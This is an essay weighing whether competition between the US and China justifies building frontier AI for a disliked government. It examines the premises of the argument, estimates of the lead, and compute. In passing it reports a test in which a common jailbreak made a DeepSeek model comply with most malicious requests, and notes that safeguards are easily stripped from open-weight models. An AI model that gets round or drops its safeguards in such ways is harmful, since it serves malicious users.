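# Building powerful AI for one's own state while disagreeing with its government: does national competition justify it?

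## The decision and who faces it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments treat that work as a source of national power, and so do many of the people who do it. Some of them also object to what their government does, a few bitterly. People often settle this conflict by arguing from competition: if their own state did not lead in AI, a worse one would, so they should help their own to lead. Anyone in a state with an AI industry who builds the technology, pays for it or votes on it faces the question of whether that argument justifies the work.

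Three invented people show how much the question varies.

An American researcher trains models at a leading AI company. She objects to the administration, especially its treatment of immigrants, and she knows her employer sells to federal agencies. She also believes China's leaders would do worse things with the same technology.

A European founder runs an AI company of twenty people and has to choose whether to take it into a local firm that is short of money and chips or an American one that has plenty of both. She has ordinary complaints about her own government and stronger ones about the American government, which she cannot vote out.

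A Chinese engineer works for a model developer in Beijing. He would be glad to see the Communist Party's rule end, but he does not want a foreign power to dominate his country, and he doubts that an American lead in AI would be good for China.

Real people have been in the researcher's position. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes fighting Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from inside the company's AI laboratory, then leaving. Chinese engineers publish fewer essays of this kind, since openly criticizing the Party can end a person's career or lead to worse.

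### The technology and who leads in it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because these models are general-purpose, the same one can draft a contract, find flaws in software or sort through intercepted messages, and the customer decides which. Developers make such a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Both making and using the model require compute, which is processing power, mostly from specialised chips.

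Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and let anyone download the weights for free. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire points out that K3 is too large for an ordinary computer. It needs advanced chips in a data centre, and American firms make almost all of those chips.

The United States and its allies exploit this dependence through export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to certain countries. China has been catching up despite them, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). One reason is that Chinese companies can evade the controls. McGuire relays a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to manage without American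 hardware. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

K3 is an open-weight model, which means its developer publishes the weights. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) explains that companies and governments can then customise the model and run it on their own systems. McGuire warns that they can also strip out its safeguards fairly easily, and the developer cannot recall the model. Most of the leading American models are closed, so the company keeps the weights, gives customers access over the internet, and can cut them off. This difference matters to anyone who wants a say in how a government uses their work, because the Chinese engineer gives up that say when his employer publishes the weights.

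Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as able as skilled people at nearly all mental work. Gul describes American companies as pursuing AGI directly, and Chinese companies as more concerned with practical applications and spreading AI through the economy. If that is right, the two countries may not be competing for quite the same thing.

At the end of 2026 American companies lead in AI. Gul calls the frontier largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Benaich (2026) names the same three in *The State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly survey by an investor in AI companies. Dozens of Chinese developers follow some months behind, though estimates of the gap differ. In July Axios responded to K3 by reporting that the American lead was gone. Two weeks later, an estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations interview put China six to eight months behind, and in late November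 Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility of nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Neither Gul nor Benaich counts a European company among the leaders.

### The state and its government

The state is the lasting political body, with its people and institutions, and the government is whoever runs it for now. Much of the competition argument's appeal depends on this distinction. An American researcher can tell herself that she works for the country, and that the president's term ends in January 2029 while the laboratories, data centres and trained engineers will remain.

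Models become outdated much faster than governments change. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was the company's flagship until its successor arrived in June 2026, and by mid-July, Axios noted, K3 had already passed it in a widely watched ranking of text models. A model that the researcher trains this year will be used mostly under this year's government. The next government will inherit capacity, such as chips, power supply, skilled people and the habit of buying from certain firms. So "I do it for the state" fairly describes training young engineers or building a data centre, but not delivering a tool to an agency next month. The next government may also be worse, so people who like the present one have reason to think about the distinction between state and government too.

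The line between state and government is much harder to draw in China. The Party has governed since 1949, and the constitution makes its leadership part of the definition of the political system. The engineer can love China without loving the Party, but no election will give someone else control of what he built. The founder, by contrast, has several governments to consider. Her company answers to its national government and the European Union, and if she goes to the American firm, the US government could also exert control over her work.

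AI might also change how long "for now" lasts. Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race*, a short post on an economics blog, says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI may turn into "the bad guy itself". It adds that the United States is not always a force for good and might become worse to the extent that it can act without constraint. If a lead in AI loosens the constraints on the government that holds it, the researcher cannot treat the state's gain as separate from the government's.

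### How deep the disagreement goes

People who say that they disagree with their government can mean three quite different things.

They may disagree over ordinary policy, such as taxes, tariffs, energy or AI itself. In July 2026 a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). A month earlier, more than thirty people from industry and universities had cited international competition in urging the administration to change course and free one of Anthropic's models (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*). A person can sign either letter and keep working. Everyone in a democracy loses some votes, and someone who stopped work over each loss could not work for any state. Continuing to work despite this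 kind of disagreement needs no special excuse, so the competition argument is hardly needed.

Or they may think that the government commits serious rights violations, such as detaining people without trial, spying on whole populations, or killing civilians in a war. They can believe this and still accept that the government won its election fairly. Elected presidents waged the Vietnam War, which Marginal Revolution uses as its example of American wrongdoing. Their responsibility then depends on how closely their own work is connected to the harm. Philosophers discuss this as complicity, the moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. One contract may be closely connected to the harm and another barely connected, so it can be sensible to refuse a particular task and carry on with the rest. In this case, the competition argument has to outweigh harm to particular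 people.

The deepest disagreement is over legitimacy, meaning whether the government has any right to rule. It may never have won a free election, or it may have won one and now be dismantling whatever could remove it. Even harmless-looking work then comes into question, because tax revenue, prestige and technical skill all help the rulers stay in power. The Chinese engineer is in this position. He is not thereby obliged to stop, since his compatriots still need medicine and defence, and rejecting the Party gives him no reason to want another state to be dominant. But he lacks the usual remedies for a policy dispute, because he cannot vote the Party out and a petition like the one from the American workers could put him in prison. His remaining options are to do the work, quietly do something else, or emigrate.

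A government's actions can also move a person's objection from one level to the next. Democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press and other checks by an elected government, happens in steps, many of which look like ordinary policy at the time. The American researcher may have to ask herself every year which objection she has. Her anger is a bad guide, since ordinary policies such as taxes also make people furious. Two of her colleagues could agree on every fact about China and still decide differently, because one thinks the administration is wrong and the other thinks it has forfeited its claim to govern.

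### Four ways of building for one's state

"Building for one's state" is an equally loose phrase. Most often it means advancing frontier AI at a private firm based there, or investing in one. The state gains taxes, expertise and legal power over the company, while the customers may be anywhere. The work may also not belong clearly to one country. The research group Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so a European working in London can help advance the American frontier. An open-weight release makes the link to one state weaker still, since foreigners get the same model as the home state. Even so, giving a model away may strengthen the country that does it. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its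 industrial dominance.

Selling AI to the civil government is often less troubling than military work, but how troubling it is depends on the agency and the task. Few people object to an AI system that helps a tax office answer letters. Police forces and immigration agencies are also part of civil government, however, and the first complaint in Turner's essay is that Google supports the supply chain of immigration enforcement.

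The competition argument most directly supports working for the military or the intelligence services, because they would face a rival. Some people who despise their government would rather help it deter a foreign attack than police its own cities. In the United States, this work is also hard to avoid. The Intercept, a news outlet, sued to obtain records of it, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which include all three companies at the frontier. An American researcher therefore cannot count on avoiding military work by moving to another leading laboratory, and a model she trained for general use can reach the armed forces under a contract somebody else signs.

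The last way is to back national AI spending as a voter or an official, which requires no technical skill. An official who drafts the budget may have far more influence than a voter, whose single vote changes almost nothing. Public funding also tends to continue after the government that approved it leaves office. It can pay for university computers or for a surveillance system, so a voter who favours "investment in AI" has yet to specify which uses she supports.

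The depth of the disagreement and the kind of work have to be considered together. Someone who objects only to the government's tax policy can write software for the navy with a clear conscience. Someone who thinks the government commits grave abuses might continue general research but refuse to work on the contract with the agency responsible, if the employer allows it. Someone who denies the government's right to rule would find it hard to justify even working for the tax office.

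### The argument and the questions it raises

The competition argument, in brief, is that the state that leads in the most powerful AI will gain great power over the others, and a rival would use that power worse than one's own state would. The conclusion is that one should help one's own state lead, even while objecting to its government.

The first half of this argument has official support. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission paper calls AI a contest that "will shape the global balance of power for decades". But the argument names no country, so the American researcher can treat China as the rival and the Chinese engineer can treat the United States as the rival. Both can be right if "worse" means worse for their own compatriots, but not if it means worse for the world. In the first case, the argument gives each of them a reason to push harder against the other. The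 European founder has to decide first whether "one's own state" means her country, Europe, or an alliance under American leadership.

Accepting the argument does not commit a person to every job that a government uses it to justify. Turner holds that a company can side with the democracies against China and still refuse some of what the Trump administration asks for. People who reject the argument may still have other reasons to build AI, such as curing diseases or paying the rent, and those reasons need to be judged separately.

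Once a person knows how deeply they disagree with their government and what kind of work they are being offered, they can consider the following questions. The questions are in this order because an unfavorable answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. How far ahead is the leading state, how long will that last, and what would a lead of that size allow it to do?
2. Does going faster make a good outcome more likely, or does the hurry itself create the danger?
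3. How much does one person's or one company's work change, given that somebody else might do it anyway?
4. What will the government do with the technology, especially to the people it rules?
5. Is the rival really worse, by a standard that one would also apply at home?
6. If one's state cannot lead, does it still need AI of its own, so that no other state can switch it off?
7. Can a supplier set limits on what the state does with its AI, and make them hold?
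8. If not, does a person achieve more by staying, by protesting or by leaving?

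## The argument from competition, premise by premise

A claim about rival states does not tell anyone which job to take. To get from "a worse state would lead otherwise" to "I should do this work", the competition argument needs six premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever one does.
2. It matters greatly which state leads.
3. The likely rival would use a lead worse than one's own state would.
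4. One's own work adds to one's own state's lead.
5. The country can still correct or replace its government.
6. One has no better option.

If all six premises are true, one should do the work, even for a government one objects to. If any is false, that conclusion fails, though a weaker one often still holds.

### What depends on each premise

The best-known defence of the idea that somebody will build powerful AI anyway is *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He thinks the method is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He argues that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no way to make them stop. If he is wrong, refusing to build powerful AI might delay it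 for everyone instead of handing it to a rival.

But if he is right, the American researcher has a different problem. Her work adds little to America's lead if another American laboratory would build the same model nearly as fast. People in AI companies can say "somebody will build it anyway" to ease their guilt and "the country needs us" to feel useful, but each claim weakens the other. The researcher can believe both only if she is unusually hard to replace, or if the people who would otherwise build the model are in China.

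How much it matters which state leads depends on what a lead allows it to do. In the extreme case, the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its technology is far enough ahead for it to dominate all other states. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that losing is much less frightening without such an advantage, because the other states could resist the winner together and might catch up. A country that fell behind would then lose income and some security, as it would with any other major technology. Those losses might justify subsidising an AI industry, but they would hardly justify arming a government that one believes is committing grave abuses.

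If the rival would behave no worse with a lead than one's own state would, people in other countries have little reason to care which one wins. Citizens of the two countries may still care, since even a decent foreign power will put its own people first.

A particular job may not advance a country's lead in AI even when the industry as a whole does. Software that helps an agency find and deport people does nothing to keep the United States ahead of China. At most, an employer could claim that the contract funds research that does. Someone can still believe that their country should lead, but that belief doesn't help justify such a job.

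The chance of correcting the government matters because a lead in AI could outlast the reasons for wanting it. A government may be better than its rival today and worse in ten years. Amodei concedes that some safeguards that stop democracies from turning their armies and intelligence services on their own populations are already eroding in some places. Someone who doubts that her government can still be corrected may want the rival to lose anyway, but she cannot justify giving her own government more power than the rival's defeat requires.

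Finally, the researcher may have a better option than building powerful AI for their state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour agreements between states, with compliance checks and penalties for violations. Amodei doubts that anyone could persuade the autocracies to agree. But an individual has more options than a state. Even if no treaty is possible, the researcher might do more good by working on AI safety, or at a company that turns down certain contracts.

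Doubts about the separate premises add up. If each of the six independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 26 percent. The premises are not independent, and a one-in-four chance of helping to prevent a dictatorship could still be worth a career. But anyone who takes up the work for that reason also has to count the modest chance that it will cause a disaster.

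### Democracy, national interest and duty

The argument's advocates agree that America should lead and disagree about why.

Amodei's reason is the defence of democracy. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips away from adversaries. The aim was "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)", in a passage the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024). The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* points out that he also proposed using the same technology to defeat censorship and so help democratise authoritarian countries.

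In his darker January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse, whereas AI would not. He also fears a runaway lead, because each generation of AI can help to build the next. Even a stable balance of power would not reassure him, since each autocracy could still crush its own population. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the worst threat because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI rank second, and he would arm them only within limits. He also lists AI companies as a threat.

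Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the case to American policymakers by describing two possible futures. In the good one, Washington has tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the outputs. American AI is one to two years ahead, and democracies set the rules. In the bad one, Chinese models trail by only a few months and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

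Anthropic's main claim is that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and that elected governments should be responsible for those rules. As examples of the alternative, the company cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and China's export of such tools to other autocrats. It also argues that a government that controls a new model can put the model's abilities to military use within weeks, and says the Chinese armed forces already use models from the developer DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

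The company also argues that a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because in a close race companies feel pressure to skip precautions and governments hesitate to regulate. It says Chinese developers are already less careful. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These figures are evidence of carelessness but little evidence of tyranny, and better Chinese regulation could improve them without a change of regime.

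In this paper, Anthropic barely discusses how an American government might abuse the lead. All the leading laboratories in the good future it describes are American, so for the European founder "democracies lead" means that the United States leads. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a think tank, argues that not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that democracies should pool their power generation, capital and supply chains.

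Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), partly fills the gap. His coalition would admit any state that meets its standards, perhaps eventually the whole world, and members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. One safeguard he proposes would stop the US government from buying Americans' data from private companies and analysing it in bulk. Current law allows this, so by his own test the United States does not yet qualify.

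Anthropic has a lot of money at stake in this argument. When the January essay appeared, The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps the immigration agency ICE track migrants. Critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. The measures it asks for in *2028* would hold back its Chinese competitors and promote American AI abroad. None of this makes the argument false, and some measures Amodei asks for would burden his own company, such as mandatory testing with a government power to block dangerous models. But Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims about China against sources that do not sell AI.

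In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a blunter case in an essay series with a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the series reportedly influenced US policy circles. Aschenbrenner also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain from the boom he forecast. His language already seems dated. Two years later, Anthropic warned against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

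The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". The plan mentions allies, but its goal is American dominance, and free elections in China would probably not change that goal much. This is the national-interest version of the argument. The plan comes from the administration that would hold the lead, so it is weak evidence for anyone who distrusts that administration.

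National interest is also a convenient argument for companies that dislike regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has told the government that rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* traces the funding of Build American AI, a group whose director attacks prominent critics of AI, to a political fund. The fund's backers include the venture capital firm a16z, a co-founder of Palantir, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million.

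In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley owes its rise partly to the American state, and that its engineers have an obligation to help defend the country. Both work for Palantir, Karp as its chief executive, and the company benefits if readers feel this obligation. The obligation does not depend on the rival being a tyranny, since a country can need defending against anyone. But it leaves open how engineers should repay the debt. Doctors and teachers repay it too, and owing something to one's country does not mean owing it to whichever agency offers a contract.

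### Good for the nation or good for the world

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate two claims that advocates often treat as one. The first is that a state should race to AGI because winning serves its own interest. The second is that it should race because its victory would be much better for the world.

On their definition, a state is racing if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. The self-interested case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, the nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage, and some other state is racing or likely to. All four can hold even if the rival's regime is no worse than the state's own.

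They represent the advocates' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. State A's score comes first in each cell, and only the order of the numbers matters:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A scores higher by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

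Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these scores overstate the case for racing because they leave out the catastrophes that haste could cause. Tegmark argues that the entente strategy damages US national security whatever one's ethical views, since in a race to AGI "the only winners will be machines".

The moral version can favour only one of the two countries, so the American researcher, the Chinese engineer, or both should stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it more demanding and think their objections defeat it too. That seems a little hasty, because a state could have a moral reason to run risks that its own interest would not justify, if the alternative were a worldwide dictatorship. Still, a catastrophe that killed a hundred million people would count against racing on either version.

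The self-interested version of the argument has a further gap when applied to someone choosing a job. National interest gives a government a reason to act, but it gives a researcher one only if she owes something special to her compatriots or thinks the world gains when her country does.

### Whether the Chinese engineer can say the same

If "my country must lead" justifies the American researcher's work, it ought to justify the Chinese engineer's.

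He has plenty of material. American advocates have openly proposed military superiority over his country and AI tools to break its censorship. Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In Anthropic's good future, Washington uses its lead as leverage over Beijing on matters that include trade. The engineer need not like the Party to find this alarming. He may well have read some of it, since AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes how an influential WeChat account summarised Amodei's January essay faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant". (A kind summary is not agreement, of course.)

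*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, faults him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which then arms in response. Some people who aren't on the left also see China's side of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls, but he writes in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others would "presumably be the United States".

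The researcher can answer that her argument depends on which regime would use the lead worse, not on nationality, and she thinks China's would. She can add that Americans, unlike the Chinese, can vote their government out. The Human Rights Foundation (2026), which campaigns against authoritarian governments, reports that journalists, labour advocates and lawyers who challenge AI-related harms in China have been silenced, so the lack of visible opposition there is no sign of consent. On this view, her argument succeeds and the engineer's fails, because his government would keep whatever power he gave it.

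I think this is the strongest reply for someone who cares about the world as a whole, but it has consequences she may not welcome. Her argument no longer relies on which country is her own, so a Kenyan, a Brazilian or the Chinese engineer would have the same reason to help the United States lead. Her conclusion also depends on how her government behaves. If it began to dismantle elections, she could not keep using the argument out of loyalty.

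A patriot would keep "my country" in the argument. The patriot holds that people have special duties to their compatriots, with whom they share institutions and a future, just as they do to family and friends. On this view, the American researcher and the Chinese engineer may each put their own compatriots first without having to prove that the world would be better off.

This reply works surprisingly well for people who dislike their government. In his 1984 lecture "Is Patriotism a Virtue?", the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described patriotism as loyalty to the nation as a project that runs through generations, rather than to whoever is in power. His example was Adam von Trott, a German who joined the conservative resistance to Hitler because he wanted to remove the Nazis without destroying Germany. The regime executed him in 1944. The engineer can be a patriot in this sense, but his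 models would probably help his government stay in power, whereas Trott was trying to remove his.

Special duties also have limits. A mother may pay for a tutor for her own child, but she may not sabotage other children. Similarly, patriotism supports helping to defend one's country much more readily than helping it to dominate others. And if everyone acts on such duties, everyone can lose. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that parents who each put their own children first can leave all the children worse off. The same is true in the table above if the scores stand for the welfare of each country's people. When conscientious patriots on both sides race, each side gets 2 for its compatriots instead of 3. So the duty to compatriots is itself a reason to want an agreement with the other side.

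### The people most exposed

Both replies treat a rival's AI mainly as a danger to foreigners, but a government's own citizens are within reach of its police and are usually the first affected by how it uses new technology.

The evidence from China fits this. *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian think tank ASPI, documents how the Chinese Communist Party uses large language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Some of the targets are abroad, but much of the effort goes into managing the population at home. ASPI also found that the Party has created markets that reward private companies for finding new ways to censor, so an engineer at a commercial developer cannot assume that such work happens elsewhere.

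Amodei agrees that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI, and adds that they have no voice in what their government does. Current Affairs uses this concession against him. It argues that whether a state is authoritarian at home is a separate question from whether it is aggressive abroad, and that Americans should fear the aggression. It also calls China more trustworthy abroad than the United States, which is a much larger claim and needs its own evidence.

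The narrower point seriously weakens the competition argument. If the worst effects of Chinese AI fall on people in China, an American lead may do little to prevent them, because a government does not need the world's best model to watch its own citizens. Even in the future Anthropic considers good, China gets AI comparable to America's 2028 models by 2029 or 2030. The delay would affect Chinese patients and scientists as well as the police, which fits poorly with the company's statement that it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people.

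Anthropic's partial answer is that China exports its surveillance technology, so people in other countries are harmed too, and that fewer chips for China would make repression more expensive everywhere. Amodei thinks a coalition with predominant AI could go further, containing the autocracies and limiting what they do to their own people, but he does not explain how it would do this inside a nuclear-armed state.

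The same reasoning applies to the American researcher. Beating China would not protect the people her government could most easily harm with her models. They live in the United States, and some of them are the immigrants whose treatment made her object.

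## How large the lead is and what it would give

Analysts usually measure the American lead in months, by asking how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model. This requires a single scale for models tested on different tasks. Epoch AI builds one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by combining results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

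The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall score was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out in December 2025, so on this measure Z.ai was six months behind. In hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model that Anthropic had released in February, four months earlier.

Other analysts compare test results directly and give the gap as a percentage. These include Stanford University's AI Index, which Business Today (2026) summarised, and Bloomberg Intelligence, whose figures appear in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Washington think tank CNAS gives a wide range in months, in a report translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The newest figures, from 4 December, are in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached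 a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | How far China is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | best models on its index | seven months on average, between four and 14 |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | top models' performance | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about eight months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | models' performance | 6 percent, down from 9 in May |
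| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | about six months |
| CNAS, in 虎嗅网 | 2026 | AI capability overall | three to 12 months |
| EconoTimes | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed US models | level with one of them within 93 days, 11 to 12 index points below the best |

The percentages are the least useful of these measures because they depend heavily on how hard the test is. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 99.5 percent. Both scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference to show. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent. Someone could therefore cite the first test to argue that the gap has closed or the second to argue that it is enormous.

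CAISI keeps the software test private so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. That matters because developers tend to rate their own models highly. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on software tasks that no model had seen. In his Council on Foreign Relations interview, McGuire cites a joint American and British government assessment to dispute Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but Epoch AI, which does not, reached a similar result.

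The gap in ability can also change while the gap in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 index points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. In 2026 the best open-weight models were eight points behind the best closed ones, which Epoch AI equates to four months. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months, so the frontier has most likely sped up. If so, a four-month gap now represents a larger difference in ability than it used to.

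These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true American lead may be somewhat longer. They also don't measure how widely each country's models are used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mostly because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as American ones. According to CNAS, they cost up to 17 times less than comparable American models. Anthropic concedes in *2028* that China could make up for having slightly weaker AI if it spread that AI through its economy and security services faster than the democracies did, and sold it cheaply abroad.

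### Chips and algorithms

The gap in compute is much wider than the gap between models. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans, which projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. The comparison understates American production because Google and Amazon also make chips. It also omits the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad, so it is a poor guide to how much compute those companies can use. Anthropic relies on a second study to compare available compute. That study estimates that the United States would have about eleven times as much as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls.

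Anthropic concludes from these numbers that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Several Chinese executives support part of this reasoning by naming the shortage of chips as a main constraint, and one called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". But inferring a lead of one or two years from eleven times the chips assumes that chips largely determine how good the models are.

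In May, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI performance had historically come from using more compute. But in December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the gains of recent years had come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability out of the same chips. He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the figure.

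Thirty thousand Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, could do 10²⁶ operations in about three months at a typical rate of use. China's largest technology companies probably have access to that many H100s or their equivalent.

Some of Kaplan's evidence concerns reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage. They nevertheless scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

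Anthropic had an answer to this ready in May. Algorithmic improvements, it wrote, are "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

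If one country had eleven times the research compute of another and equally good researchers, it would progress about 2.9 times as fast according to the formula. That is a large advantage, but it is probably an overestimate, because the factor of eleven covers all AI compute, much of which is used to serve customers rather than for research.

Better methods may also help more when a developer has more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips would gain less from copying such a technique.

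Compute still matters after Kaplan's disclosure, and Kaplan ranks it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but the kind of lead it gives has changed. It lets American companies run many more experiments, so they will tend to find new methods first. But once a method exists, a competitor with far fewer chips may be able to use it, and customs controls can't stop ideas from crossing borders. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks AI progress could accelerate even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms.

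On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for any plan that relies on watching large computing clusters, because smaller, unwatched ones might soon be dangerous. Another user replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more. Even so, a two-year lead based on compute looks less secure than it did in May. The American researcher's ideas may now add more to her country's lead than another warehouse of chips would, but they are also easier to leak.

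### From a lead to domination

Some American officials believe that the first country to build superintelligence would win for good. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), attributes this view to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sheehan says Bessent fears that a superintelligent China could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this, and says that people who work in nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept.

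To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker has to find its submarines and mobile launchers, disable nearly all of them at once, and be sure enough of success to try. Better AI might help with each of these, but an attacker who overlooked one submarine could lose several cities.

The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that being first is not enough to dominate a rival. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union, which consolidated its control of eastern Europe in those years. The United States had few bombs at first, and using them would have meant another great war. To bring domination, a seven-month lead in AI would have to be worth far more than that four-year monopoly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning a race to AGI would bring complete domination over the losers, rather than an advantage that might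 become domination if the gap were large enough.

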